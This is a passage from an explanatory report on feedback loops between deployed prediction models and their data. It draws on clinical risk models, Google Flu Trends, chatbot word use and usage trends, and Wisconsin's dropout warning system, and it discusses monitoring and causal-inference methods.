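A model refitted to these records will estimate the flagged group's risk at 30 percent. If clinicians treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 50 percent, they will stop treating this group, and the 60 events that treatment would have prevented will occur. The next refit will raise the estimate back to 60 percent, and treatment will resume. Risk estimates, treatments and event rates would keep drifting without any change in the disease.

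In a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining and related situations. They used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions and simulated models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) reports that the admissions were to two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

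After a single retraining, a mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged. In another scenario, a new mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

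The researchers knew what caused the losses because they chose the scenarios themselves. A hospital would find the cause harder to identify, particularly with two models. For the mortality model, the kidney model's effect on patients counts as world change, because it would have happened whatever the mortality model predicted. An analyst with only the mortality model's log could not distinguish this effect from that of a new drug or a milder season. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence clinical decisions, since most remedies others have proposed need this information.

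### What to monitor, and on which patients

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to monitor a model that influences treatment. Its example model predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician sees the patient's predicted risk and either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient without one. The model gives a separate risk for each option. The hospital approved the model based on its PPV and its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event.

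Feng and colleagues define the model's own performance by what would happen if every patient received a given option $a$. For PPV, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(Y(a) = 1 \mid \text{model predicts readmission under } a\big) \ge c$$

where $Y(a)$ is the patient's outcome under option $a$ and $c$ is a threshold. The PPV in ordinary records is lower than this if clinicians tend to treat high-risk patients, and the NPV is higher.

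The least strict of the three monitoring criteria requires the average PPV and NPV to stay above their thresholds. A stricter one requires this in each of several subgroups chosen beforehand, such as those defined by a protected attribute. The strictest requires that no group of patients, however small, has predictions that are too extreme. For example, if the model gives some patients a risk of 90 percent and the tolerance is 2 points, their true risk must be at least 88 percent.

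A hospital could check each criterion using ordinary records or data from patients it randomly assigns to the two options with known probabilities. To estimate PPV or NPV from either source, the analyst weights each patient by the inverse of the probability that the patient would receive the option they did. In the example above, a quarter of the 200 flagged patients went untreated, so each untreated patient counts as four. Their 30 events count as 120 out of 200, which gives the correct PPV of 60 percent. If clinicians had left only 4 of the 200 untreated, each would count as 50, and one more or one fewer event would change the estimate by 25 percentage points.

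The strictest criterion does not need these weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the risk that the model predicted for the treatment that the patient actually received. The requirements differ accordingly:

| Criterion | With randomised treatment | With ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Overlap, which the hospital can guarantee by design | Overlap, no unrecorded reasons for treatment, and a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments |
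| PPV and NPV in chosen subgroups | The same, plus initial figures for each subgroup | The same as for the average, plus initial figures for each subgroup |
| No over-confident predictions | No causal assumption | No unrecorded reasons for treatment |

"No unrecorded reasons" means that, among patients with the same recorded information, the choice of treatment is independent of how they would have fared under either option. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability. The hospital cannot verify it from the records.

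All the procedures use a cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. Suppose the required PPV is 60 percent. Each flagged patient who has no event adds 0.6 to the sum, and each who has one subtracts 0.4. If the true PPV is 60 percent, the sum stays level on average. If it is 50 percent, the sum grows by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient. Because the date of any deterioration is unknown, the procedure calculates the sum from every possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest sum exceeds a limit. In the example above, an analyst who ignored treatment would see the sum grow by an average of 0.3 per flagged patient, and the alarm would soon go off even though the model was as good as before.

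Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients. They trained a model on 5,000 of them, froze it, and changed the true risks after monitoring 500 patients. The change was 10 or 20 percentage points, downwards for patients above 50 percent risk and upwards for those below. It applied to only one of the two treatment options, and it affected all patients, a subgroup that the monitor tracked, or a subgroup that the monitor defined wrongly, which made twelve settings in total. The researchers set the limits so that the procedures would raise false alarms in at most 10 percent of runs over 4,000 patients.

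In the version with ordinary records, clinicians followed the model closely. For instance, if follow-up lowered a patient's predicted risk by 50 percentage points, the probability of follow-up was 95 percent. In the randomised version, that probability was 73 percent, so the randomisation still favoured the option the model recommended.

The procedure that ignored treatment was among the slowest to detect the change in some settings, but the fastest when all patients were affected. That speed is partly an artefact, since the measured PPV had already fallen substantially when the model went into use. Among the procedures that allowed for treatment, the one for over-confident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. The ranking of the other two depended on how widespread the change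 was and whether it fell within a subgroup that the monitor tracked.

Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. Going without follow-up was more common in the ordinary records, so they contained more patients whose outcomes could reveal the second kind of change. Randomised data and ordinary records gave similar results for over-confident predictions. Feng and colleagues conclude that this hospital could reasonably monitor over-confidence with ordinary records, without randomising anyone.

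An alarm from this procedure is more specific than a fall in measured PPV because, if the assumption about unrecorded reasons holds, a change in who receives treatment cannot explain the alarm. But Feng and colleagues warn that either the model may have deteriorated or its predictions may have been wrong from the start, perhaps for only a small group of patients.

The model can also influence the data in ways other than through treatment. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that is more likely to readmit emergency patients because the model had earlier rated them as high-risk. The prediction then helps cause the readmission that confirms it. A model might also lead some patients to leave the hospital system, or insurers to cover different treatments.

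### Following only the untreated patients

Many models predict what will happen under standard care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when it is valid to check such models only on patients who received standard care. They cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner. Clinicians' use of the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them, so the mix of untreated patients can change as clinicians' trust in a system changes.

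Average measures mislead in this situation. In the example of 1,000 patients, 850 go untreated and 70 of them have the event, a rate of 8 percent. If clinicians lose trust in the model and treat only 50 flagged patients instead of 150, 950 go untreated and 130 have the event, a rate of 14 percent. An alarm based on the average would go off because clinicians had changed their behaviour, even though the event rate stayed at 60 percent among untreated flagged patients and 5 percent among unflagged patients.

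Feng and colleagues therefore monitor conditional measures, such as the event rate among untreated patients with a given score. If treatment depends only on the score, untreated patients are representative of everyone with the same score. The analyst then doesn't need to know how often clinicians treat patients or how that rate changes over time.

The method can also tolerate some unrecorded reasons for treatment. Let $r_t(q)$ be the true risk under standard care at score $q$ and time $t$, let $o_t(q)$ be the observed rate among untreated patients, and suppose they differ by an amount $h(q)$ that stays the same over time. Then

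$$o_t(q) - o_1(q) = \big(r_t(q) - h(q)\big) - \big(r_1(q) - h(q)\big) = r_t(q) - r_1(q)$$

If clinicians always treat the sicker patients at a given score, the observed rate might be 50 percent when the true risk is 60 percent. A rise in the true risk to 70 percent would then appear as a rise from 50 to 60 percent, so the analyst would underestimate the risk but correctly measure the 10-point increase.

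This fails if clinicians begin to choose differently. A clinician who suspects the model has deteriorated may rely more on signs the hospital does not record. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which such a shift partly hid the change in risk. When the shift and the change in risk happened at the same moment, the probability of detection fell by 30 percent. They consider this timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated.

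They also examined how trust in the model affects detection. In one version, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. In another, the probability of treatment equalled the predicted risk. In the over-trust version, clinicians treated nearly everyone above 50 percent predicted risk and nearly nobody below it. Over-trust delayed detection substantially when risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. When the change affected low-risk patients as much as high-risk ones, over-trust made little difference and may even have sped up detection.

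Following the score closely therefore removes the overlap that a comparison needs, much as the bank's deterministic scores did. The monitor can no longer detect changes among the patients whom clinicians always treat, although it does not raise more false alarms. The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues notes that a more accurate model makes this problem more likely. Clinicians have good reason to follow an accurate model closely, but the hospital then has few untreated high-risk patients it can use to check whether the model is still accurate.

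Retraining can also delay an alarm. In the 2022 simulations, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, alarms went off in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often corrected the model before enough evidence accumulated. Early correction is good for patients, but an operator who wants to know whether the world changed gets no alarm to investigate. Feng and colleagues also require the hospital to keep retraining data separate from monitoring data, because using the same outcomes for both links them in a way that biases the test.

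They then tried the method on the records of 2,434 patients from a registry at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on operations between January 2018 and May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the probability of a false alarm set at 20 percent. The alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggests that the change began in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

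Feng and colleagues list three possible explanations for the drift: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' general health. Clinicians had never used this model, so it cannot have caused the drift, and all three explanations are kinds of world change. The alarm still did not show which was right. If clinicians had been using the model, a change in how they chose patients for treatment would have been another possible cause, unless one of the two assumptions about that choice held.

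The researchers also tested a version that retrained after every ten patients. Its monitor raised no alarm, but it took longer to collect its initial data and so started only in October 2020, months after the apparent change.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Treatment can also make a model look better while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from those who would benefit most.

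For example, suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 percent of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 percent without. The new policy causes 100 extra deaths. A common measure of a model's quality is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

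Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts to use it. They prove that some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

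A model's AUC can also fall when the model helps patients. In the example of 1,000 patients, treatment prevents 60 events, and the AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.72. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. How to interpret a change in AUC depends on the earlier policy and on which patients now receive treatment. A rise indicates harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, while a fall indicates benefit if it used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients. These rules assume that nothing else changed, so a hospital cannot use them to identify the cause of drift when the disease may have changed as well.

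Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no effect on outcomes. Either it did not change anyone's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that requires stable calibration would therefore reject every model that improves outcomes.

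This does not conflict with Feng and colleagues' recommendation to monitor calibration, because they measure calibration for a specified treatment. In the example of 1,000 patients, the observed rate falls from 60 to 30 percent among all flagged patients but stays at 60 percent among those left untreated, so a useful model can still pass their test.

Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide changes in the world. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model estimates a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients no longer get ECMO and die, and retraining lowers the estimate to zero. If ECMO technology then improves enough to save them, the hospital cannot learn this from its records,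 because none of these patients receives the treatment.

### What regulators ask hospitals and developers to record

The EU's AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission has also proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these systems, which could change how the duties apply.

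Developers will have to set up and document a system that actively collects performance data, and report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements for Article 6(1) "high-risk AI systems"*. Under a recital of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. That would apply to the mortality and kidney-injury models in Vaid and colleagues' simulation.

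Article 15 of the Act mentions feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A frozen sepsis model that changes who receives antibiotics does not fit this description, although it can make correct warnings look like false alarms from its first day in use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued principles on good machine-learning practice in 2021 and on predetermined change control plans in 2023. In such a plan, a developer describes future updates when it first seeks approval, so it need not apply again for each one. Both documents call for monitoring after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues say this monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance, and checking performance cannot rule out a harmful self-fulfilling model. They make the same criticism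 of a paper by the European Medicines Agency. FDA scientists co-wrote both studies by Feng and colleagues, and the agency funded the 2022 one, but neither study represents its official position.

Data on predictive performance alone would not show why performance had drifted. A hospital could report every flag and every event and still be unable to tell whether treatment had worked or the disease had become milder. It would also need to record which version of the model produced each score, whether the clinician saw the score, what treatment followed and when, and any other reasons for that treatment. The version records would show whether the model had changed. The records of treatments and reasons would help separate the effect of clinicians' responses to the scores from a change in the disease, at least for scores at which some patients are treated and others are not.

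More detailed records would not help for scores at which everyone receives treatment. Feng and colleagues (2022) mention the alternative of withholding recommendations from clinicians for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical.

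## Records of search engines, schools and chatbots

The operator of a search engine or a chatbot usually sees what people type next but has no record of why, whereas a hospital records the treatments it gives. Researchers have tried to infer the reasons from the timing of changes, comparisons between groups of users, and updates or cut-offs that changed what some people saw.

### Google Flu Trends

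Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu from searches. *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020) describes it as covering more than 25 countries and producing estimates up to two weeks before official reports. In the United States, it aimed to predict the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measures independently.

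*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared Google's flu estimates with the CDC's figures. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season and were more than double them at one point in the following season.

More flu would have raised both series, so it cannot explain the gap between them. Either people had begun to search more often for each case of flu, or the model had never properly captured the relation between searches and cases. Google's engineers had searched about 50 million search terms for the best matches to 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The first version of the model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside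 the usual flu season. But chance matches would explain erratic errors better than two years of overestimates.

A revision of the flu model is also an unlikely cause. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2014) dates the revisions to 2009 and 2013, and the overestimates began between those years.

Google attributed its flu model's overestimates to heavy media coverage of a severe flu season, which it said led people to search for flu-related terms for an extended period. Lazer and colleagues reply that the overestimates had begun more than a year before that season. They add that the 2009 version of the model had handled media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second point is weaker than it looks, because the 2009 version could only have been run on the bird flu searches retrospectively, and its engineers may have fitted it to both episodes.

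Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who typed "flu" might then also search for a flu treatment, and Flu Trends could count both searches. The overestimates began two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with the model's errors.

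This evidence is suggestive at best. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any jump in the data would fall near one. Google never documented the 45 search terms in its model, and *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Kou, 2015) notes that Google never released the raw data either. Lazer and colleagues had to use a public tool with national data, although Google had built the model from regional data.

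*Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) compares four large overestimates with accurate estimates from the same countries. It draws on the Bass model, which separates people who take up a behaviour independently from people who imitate others, and concludes that search data may be less reliable when social influence matters more. This fits Google's explanation, but searches prompted by Google's suggestions would also look like imitation, because Google usually bases those suggestions on other people's searches.

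Better data could have narrowed the possibilities. *Survey Data and Human Computation for Improved Flu Tracking* (2020) links people's survey answers about symptoms to their own browsing records. Suppose 2 percent of people have flu and half of them search for it, while 1 percent of healthy people also search, so that about 2 percent of the population searches. If the rate among healthy people rises to 3 percent, searches roughly double with no extra illness, and a linked survey would show that the additional searchers were healthy. To tell whether the news or a suggested search had prompted them, Google would also need to know which suggestions each person had seen.

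A later reanalysis, *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024), found that declining accuracy played a major role in the failure of 2011–12. This finding is a reason to refit the model more often, but it does not identify the cause, because both the news and the changes to search would make an old model less accurate.

The changes to search were world change for the flu model, just as the kidney model's effect was for the mortality model in the hospital simulation. They were also a model change for the search engine itself, and may have caused users to search differently.

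Google could have corrected its Flu Trends estimates without knowing what caused them to drift. Lazer and colleagues cut the average error by about half by combining the estimates with slightly older CDC data. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without formally giving a reason.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, certain words became much more common in scientific papers. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) found that these changes matched the ones ChatGPT made when researchers had it revise abstracts. Of the four research communities studied, computer scientists seemed to use ChatGPT most and mathematicians least. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. When the researchers had GPT rewrite reports from before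 ChatGPT's release, it made several of the style changes seen in later reports.

The same words also spread to speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared a group of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often with control groups of other words, using abstracts and talks from a machine-learning conference. The increase in ChatGPT's words was 3.4 standard deviations from the control average in abstracts and 5.8 in talks. A general change in scientific fashion would be unlikely to affect these words in particular, so this is good evidence that the model influenced its users. It is less clear whether speakers had read out text from ChatGPT or had picked up its vocabulary themselves.

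The later fall is harder to explain. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.29 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline around April 2024, just after researchers publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

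Writers may have started to avoid notorious words such as "delve", or newer models may have used them less. Suppose ChatGPT revises 20 percent of abstracts and adds "delve" to 5 percent of those. The word then appears in an extra 100 of every 10,000 abstracts. That excess falls to 50 if writers delete half of these instances, or if a new version of ChatGPT uses the word half as often.

In late 2024, Leiter and colleagues suggested that the decline was probably due to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. Geng and Trotta think the main cause was the words' bad reputation, and argue that a new model would have produced a later decline. The decline began in April, so their argument counts against GPT-4o, but it does not rule out earlier updates, such as the new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in January.

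An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, revise real abstracts, and some of ChatGPT's favoured words still became more common. When they told the model to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", these words became less common but did not disappear. Writers could therefore have caused the decline by giving similar instructions, and at least one newer model still overused such words. However, the paper does not compare GPT-4o-mini with older models, which may have overused them more.

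The continued rise of "significant" suggests that writers had not simply stopped using ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta pointed out this word in April 2024, but their paper received 11 citations, compared with 58 and 87 for the two best-known papers on the other words. They also note that "significant" is too common to arouse suspicion. Writers would produce this contrast if they were avoiding words with a bad reputation. But developers may have seen the same publicity and trained their models to avoid those words, which would have the same effect.

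Geng and Trotta tried Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, but it did not help. Its average score for real abstracts did not change over the years, and the score also changed little when GPT-4o-mini had revised an entire abstract.

### Who uses a chatbot, how, and which model answers

Chatbot companies can see far more than outside researchers, but their usage reports still combine several changes without separating them. In OpenAI's data for consumer accounts, work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Writing fell from 34 to 21 percent after July 2024, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

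New users probably explain part of this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. At the same time, people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks.

The size of a change in the mix of users limits how much drift it can explain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), cites OpenAI's figure that people aged 35 and over increased their share of messages by five percentage points in a year. Even if these users sent no work requests and younger users sent nothing else, this shift would lower the share of work by only five points. The age shift may have been larger over a longer period, and new users may differ in other ways. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) releases data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, so outside researchers can at least check how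 much the mix of countries matters.

Work may also have moved to other products. The consumer data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. The share of ChatGPT requests that are for work could therefore fall even as people do more work with AI.

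During the same half-year, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Existing users may have learned to delegate more, new users may have brought larger projects, or better models may have made such requests worthwhile. Any of these changes would raise the share.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations on Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the same period. It attributes part of the fall to programmers moving to its developer interface, which its coding agent, Claude Code, uses.

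Users also choose which model answers them. Among paying users, 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model in that report, compared with 45 percent of educational tasks. A simple comparison of success rates between models would therefore partly reflect differences in their tasks.

Comparing users of the same model avoids one of these problems. In its June report, Anthropic rated how much users left to Claude's judgement on a five-point scale. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork products, but Claude Code sessions also used Opus far more often. Among sessions that used Sonnet, the mid-range model, the difference was still 0.26 points, so the choice of model does not explain most of the gap. However, people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate.

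The measurements can drift too. Anthropic has Claude rate whether each conversation succeeded. If a newer version of Claude rated conversations more leniently, the success rate would rise even if users and answers stayed the same. Anthropic could check this by having the new version re-rate old conversations.

### What cohort analysis can separate

In February 2026, Claude users who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country. Because all the conversations took place in the same week, a change in the model over time cannot explain the gap. But a single week's data cannot separate the effect of learning from differences between early and late adopters.

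Cohort analysis groups people by when they joined and follows each group over time. People who join this year cannot affect the results of last year's group, so this removes one source of drift. However, it does not fully separate learning from changes in the model. Consider these invented success rates:

| Joined | January | July | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 66% | 72% |
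| July | – | 60% | 66% |
| Following January | – | – | 60% |

Two explanations would produce exactly the numbers in the table. The first is that users gain one percentage point a month from experience and nothing else changes. The second is that users learn nothing, the model improves by one point a month, and each month's new users are one point less successful than the previous month's would be with the same model. The second explanation is realistic, since companies keep improving their models and Anthropic reports that more casual users have been joining.

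The problem arises because experience equals the current date minus the joining date. Let $c$ be the joining date and $p$ the current date, and suppose the success rate, apart from a constant, is

$$\alpha c + \beta p + \gamma(p - c)$$

where $\alpha$ is the trend in who joins, $\beta$ the trend in the model or anything else that affects everyone at once, and $\gamma$ the effect of experience. Replacing these with $\alpha + \delta$, $\beta - \delta$ and $\gamma + \delta$ leaves the total unchanged for any $\delta$. As in the tutoring loop, infinitely many combinations fit the same data.

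An analyst can choose between these explanations by assuming a value for one of the trends. For example, if new users in July are as capable as those in January, $\alpha$ is zero and the data determine the other two. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones. If every cohort's success rate rises by five points in the week of a release, neither gradual learning nor a change in who joins can be the reason.

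A cohort's average can also change because people leave. Suppose half of a cohort succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, for an average of 60. If half of the less successful group leaves, the average among those who remain is 67 percent, although nobody has improved. A company can correct for this by comparing the remaining users with their own average at the start, which in this example was also 67 percent.

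Anthropic expects that more data will let it separate learning more cleanly from the effects of who joined and who left. More months of data will help with users who leave, but separating the three steady trends will still require a further assumption. Even a reliable estimate of learning would not show where people learned. They may have improved by using Claude, which is model-caused user change, or from colleagues and courses that would have taught them the same things anyway.

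### Model updates as natural experiments

A model update affects all users on a known date, so an abrupt change in their behaviour around that date may be a reaction to it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to test whether language models narrow the range of people's ideas. They suspected that models learn users' beliefs from data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them and pass them on to the next model.

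Their data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave the public access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics branching into specific ones. To measure the diversity of users' messages, they considered random pairs of concepts $u$ and $v$ from those messages. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $|T_{uv}|$ the number in the smallest branch that contains both $u$ and $v$, diversity is

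$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

$D$ is 1 if each pair of concepts shares only the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Qiu and colleagues then used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend bends at a given date. If diversity had been falling by 0.001 a week and fell by 0.003 a week after an update, the kink would be −0.002. The design suits a gradual reaction, which would change the slope without an immediate jump. The trend in the main measure bent downwards by a statistically significant amount at all three updates for which they had data, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results, especially for the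 later GPT-3.5 update. Over the whole period, the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

The design assumes that everything else that affects diversity changes smoothly around the date of the update. Qiu and colleagues point out that rival companies did not release their models on the same dates, but other things may have changed. The earlier GPT-3.5 update came in June 2023, around when many students start their summer holidays, and fewer essay assignments could change which moral and political topics appear. GPT-4 conversations from July to November are also missing, and some GPT-4 users may have switched to GPT-3.5 during those months.

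Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to address changes in who used the site. They adjusted for each user's identity, the date, the language, the GPT-4 gap and other factors. Diversity was lower on all six measures after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure, from 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07.

A comparison group would make the design more convincing. If the site updated GPT-3.5 while GPT-4 stayed the same, a holiday should change the trend for both models, but the update should change it only for GPT-3.5. The difference between the two models' changes in trend would measure the effect of the update, as long as users did not move between the models at the same time.

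Even if the updates did reduce diversity, this would not confirm the lock-in hypothesis. Users write their own messages, so the updates must have changed either how people wrote or who used the site. But users may have been responding to a new version's abilities or style rather than to beliefs it had learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why diversity fell, and call for randomised experiments.

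### A cut-off in Wisconsin's schools

Comparing people on either side of a cut-off has an advantage over comparing people before and after an update, because both groups live through the same events. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, and labelled each as low, moderate or high risk. It ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the labels helped.

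The system was part of a slow feedback loop. Each year the state trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for instance, was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onward, so at least three of these five cohorts had received scores. If schools' responses to the scores changed who graduated, the effect would have entered the training data about five years later.

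The scores were consistently too pessimistic. This could mean that schools had helped the pupils they were warned about, as when clinicians prevent the event that a hospital model predicts. Graduation rates may also have risen for other reasons since the cohorts used for training, or the model may have been wrong from the start.

To assign the labels, the system took each pupil's predicted probability of graduating and added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03. Pupils were high risk if even the upper figure was below 0.785 and low risk if even the lower figure was above it. In practice, the high-risk label began just below a prediction of 0.755 and the low-risk label just above 0.815. Using a regression discontinuity design, as in the earlier bank example, Perdomo and colleagues compared the graduation rates of pupils just on either side of each line, in districts that logged on to the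 system at least once a year:

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates suggest that the labels helped, but both are also consistent with no effect. If the true effect were 4.8 points, a study with about four times as many pupils near the line would have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

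Pupils' chances of graduating must not jump at the cut-off for any other reason. This could happen if another programme used the same cut-off, or if schools could push particular pupils across it. Neither seems likely, because the score combined more than 40 characteristics and the state had chosen the cut-off to balance the number of pupils in each category.

The estimates include everything that schools did in response to a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state did not prescribe a response or systematically record what schools did. So if the true effect is zero, the records cannot show whether schools ignored the labels or provided help that did not work.

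Still, the estimates help to explain the pessimistic scores. White pupils with a predicted probability of about 0.35 actually graduated about 80 percent of the time, a difference of 45 percentage points. Even the upper ends of the two confidence intervals add up to less than 19 points. Successful help is unlikely to explain most of the difference, unless the labels raised graduation far more among pupils with very low scores than among those near the cut-offs. The remaining explanations are an error in the model and a rise in graduation for other reasons, which the comparison at the cut-offs cannot tell apart.

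The estimates also limit how much the high-risk label could have changed the statewide graduation rate. About 11 percent of pupils received the label each year. If it raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the statewide rate would be about half a point higher, or 1.3 points higher at the top of the confidence interval. If the effect near the cut-off is typical, any larger change in Wisconsin's graduation rate must have had some other cause.

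## Experiments that vary the model's output

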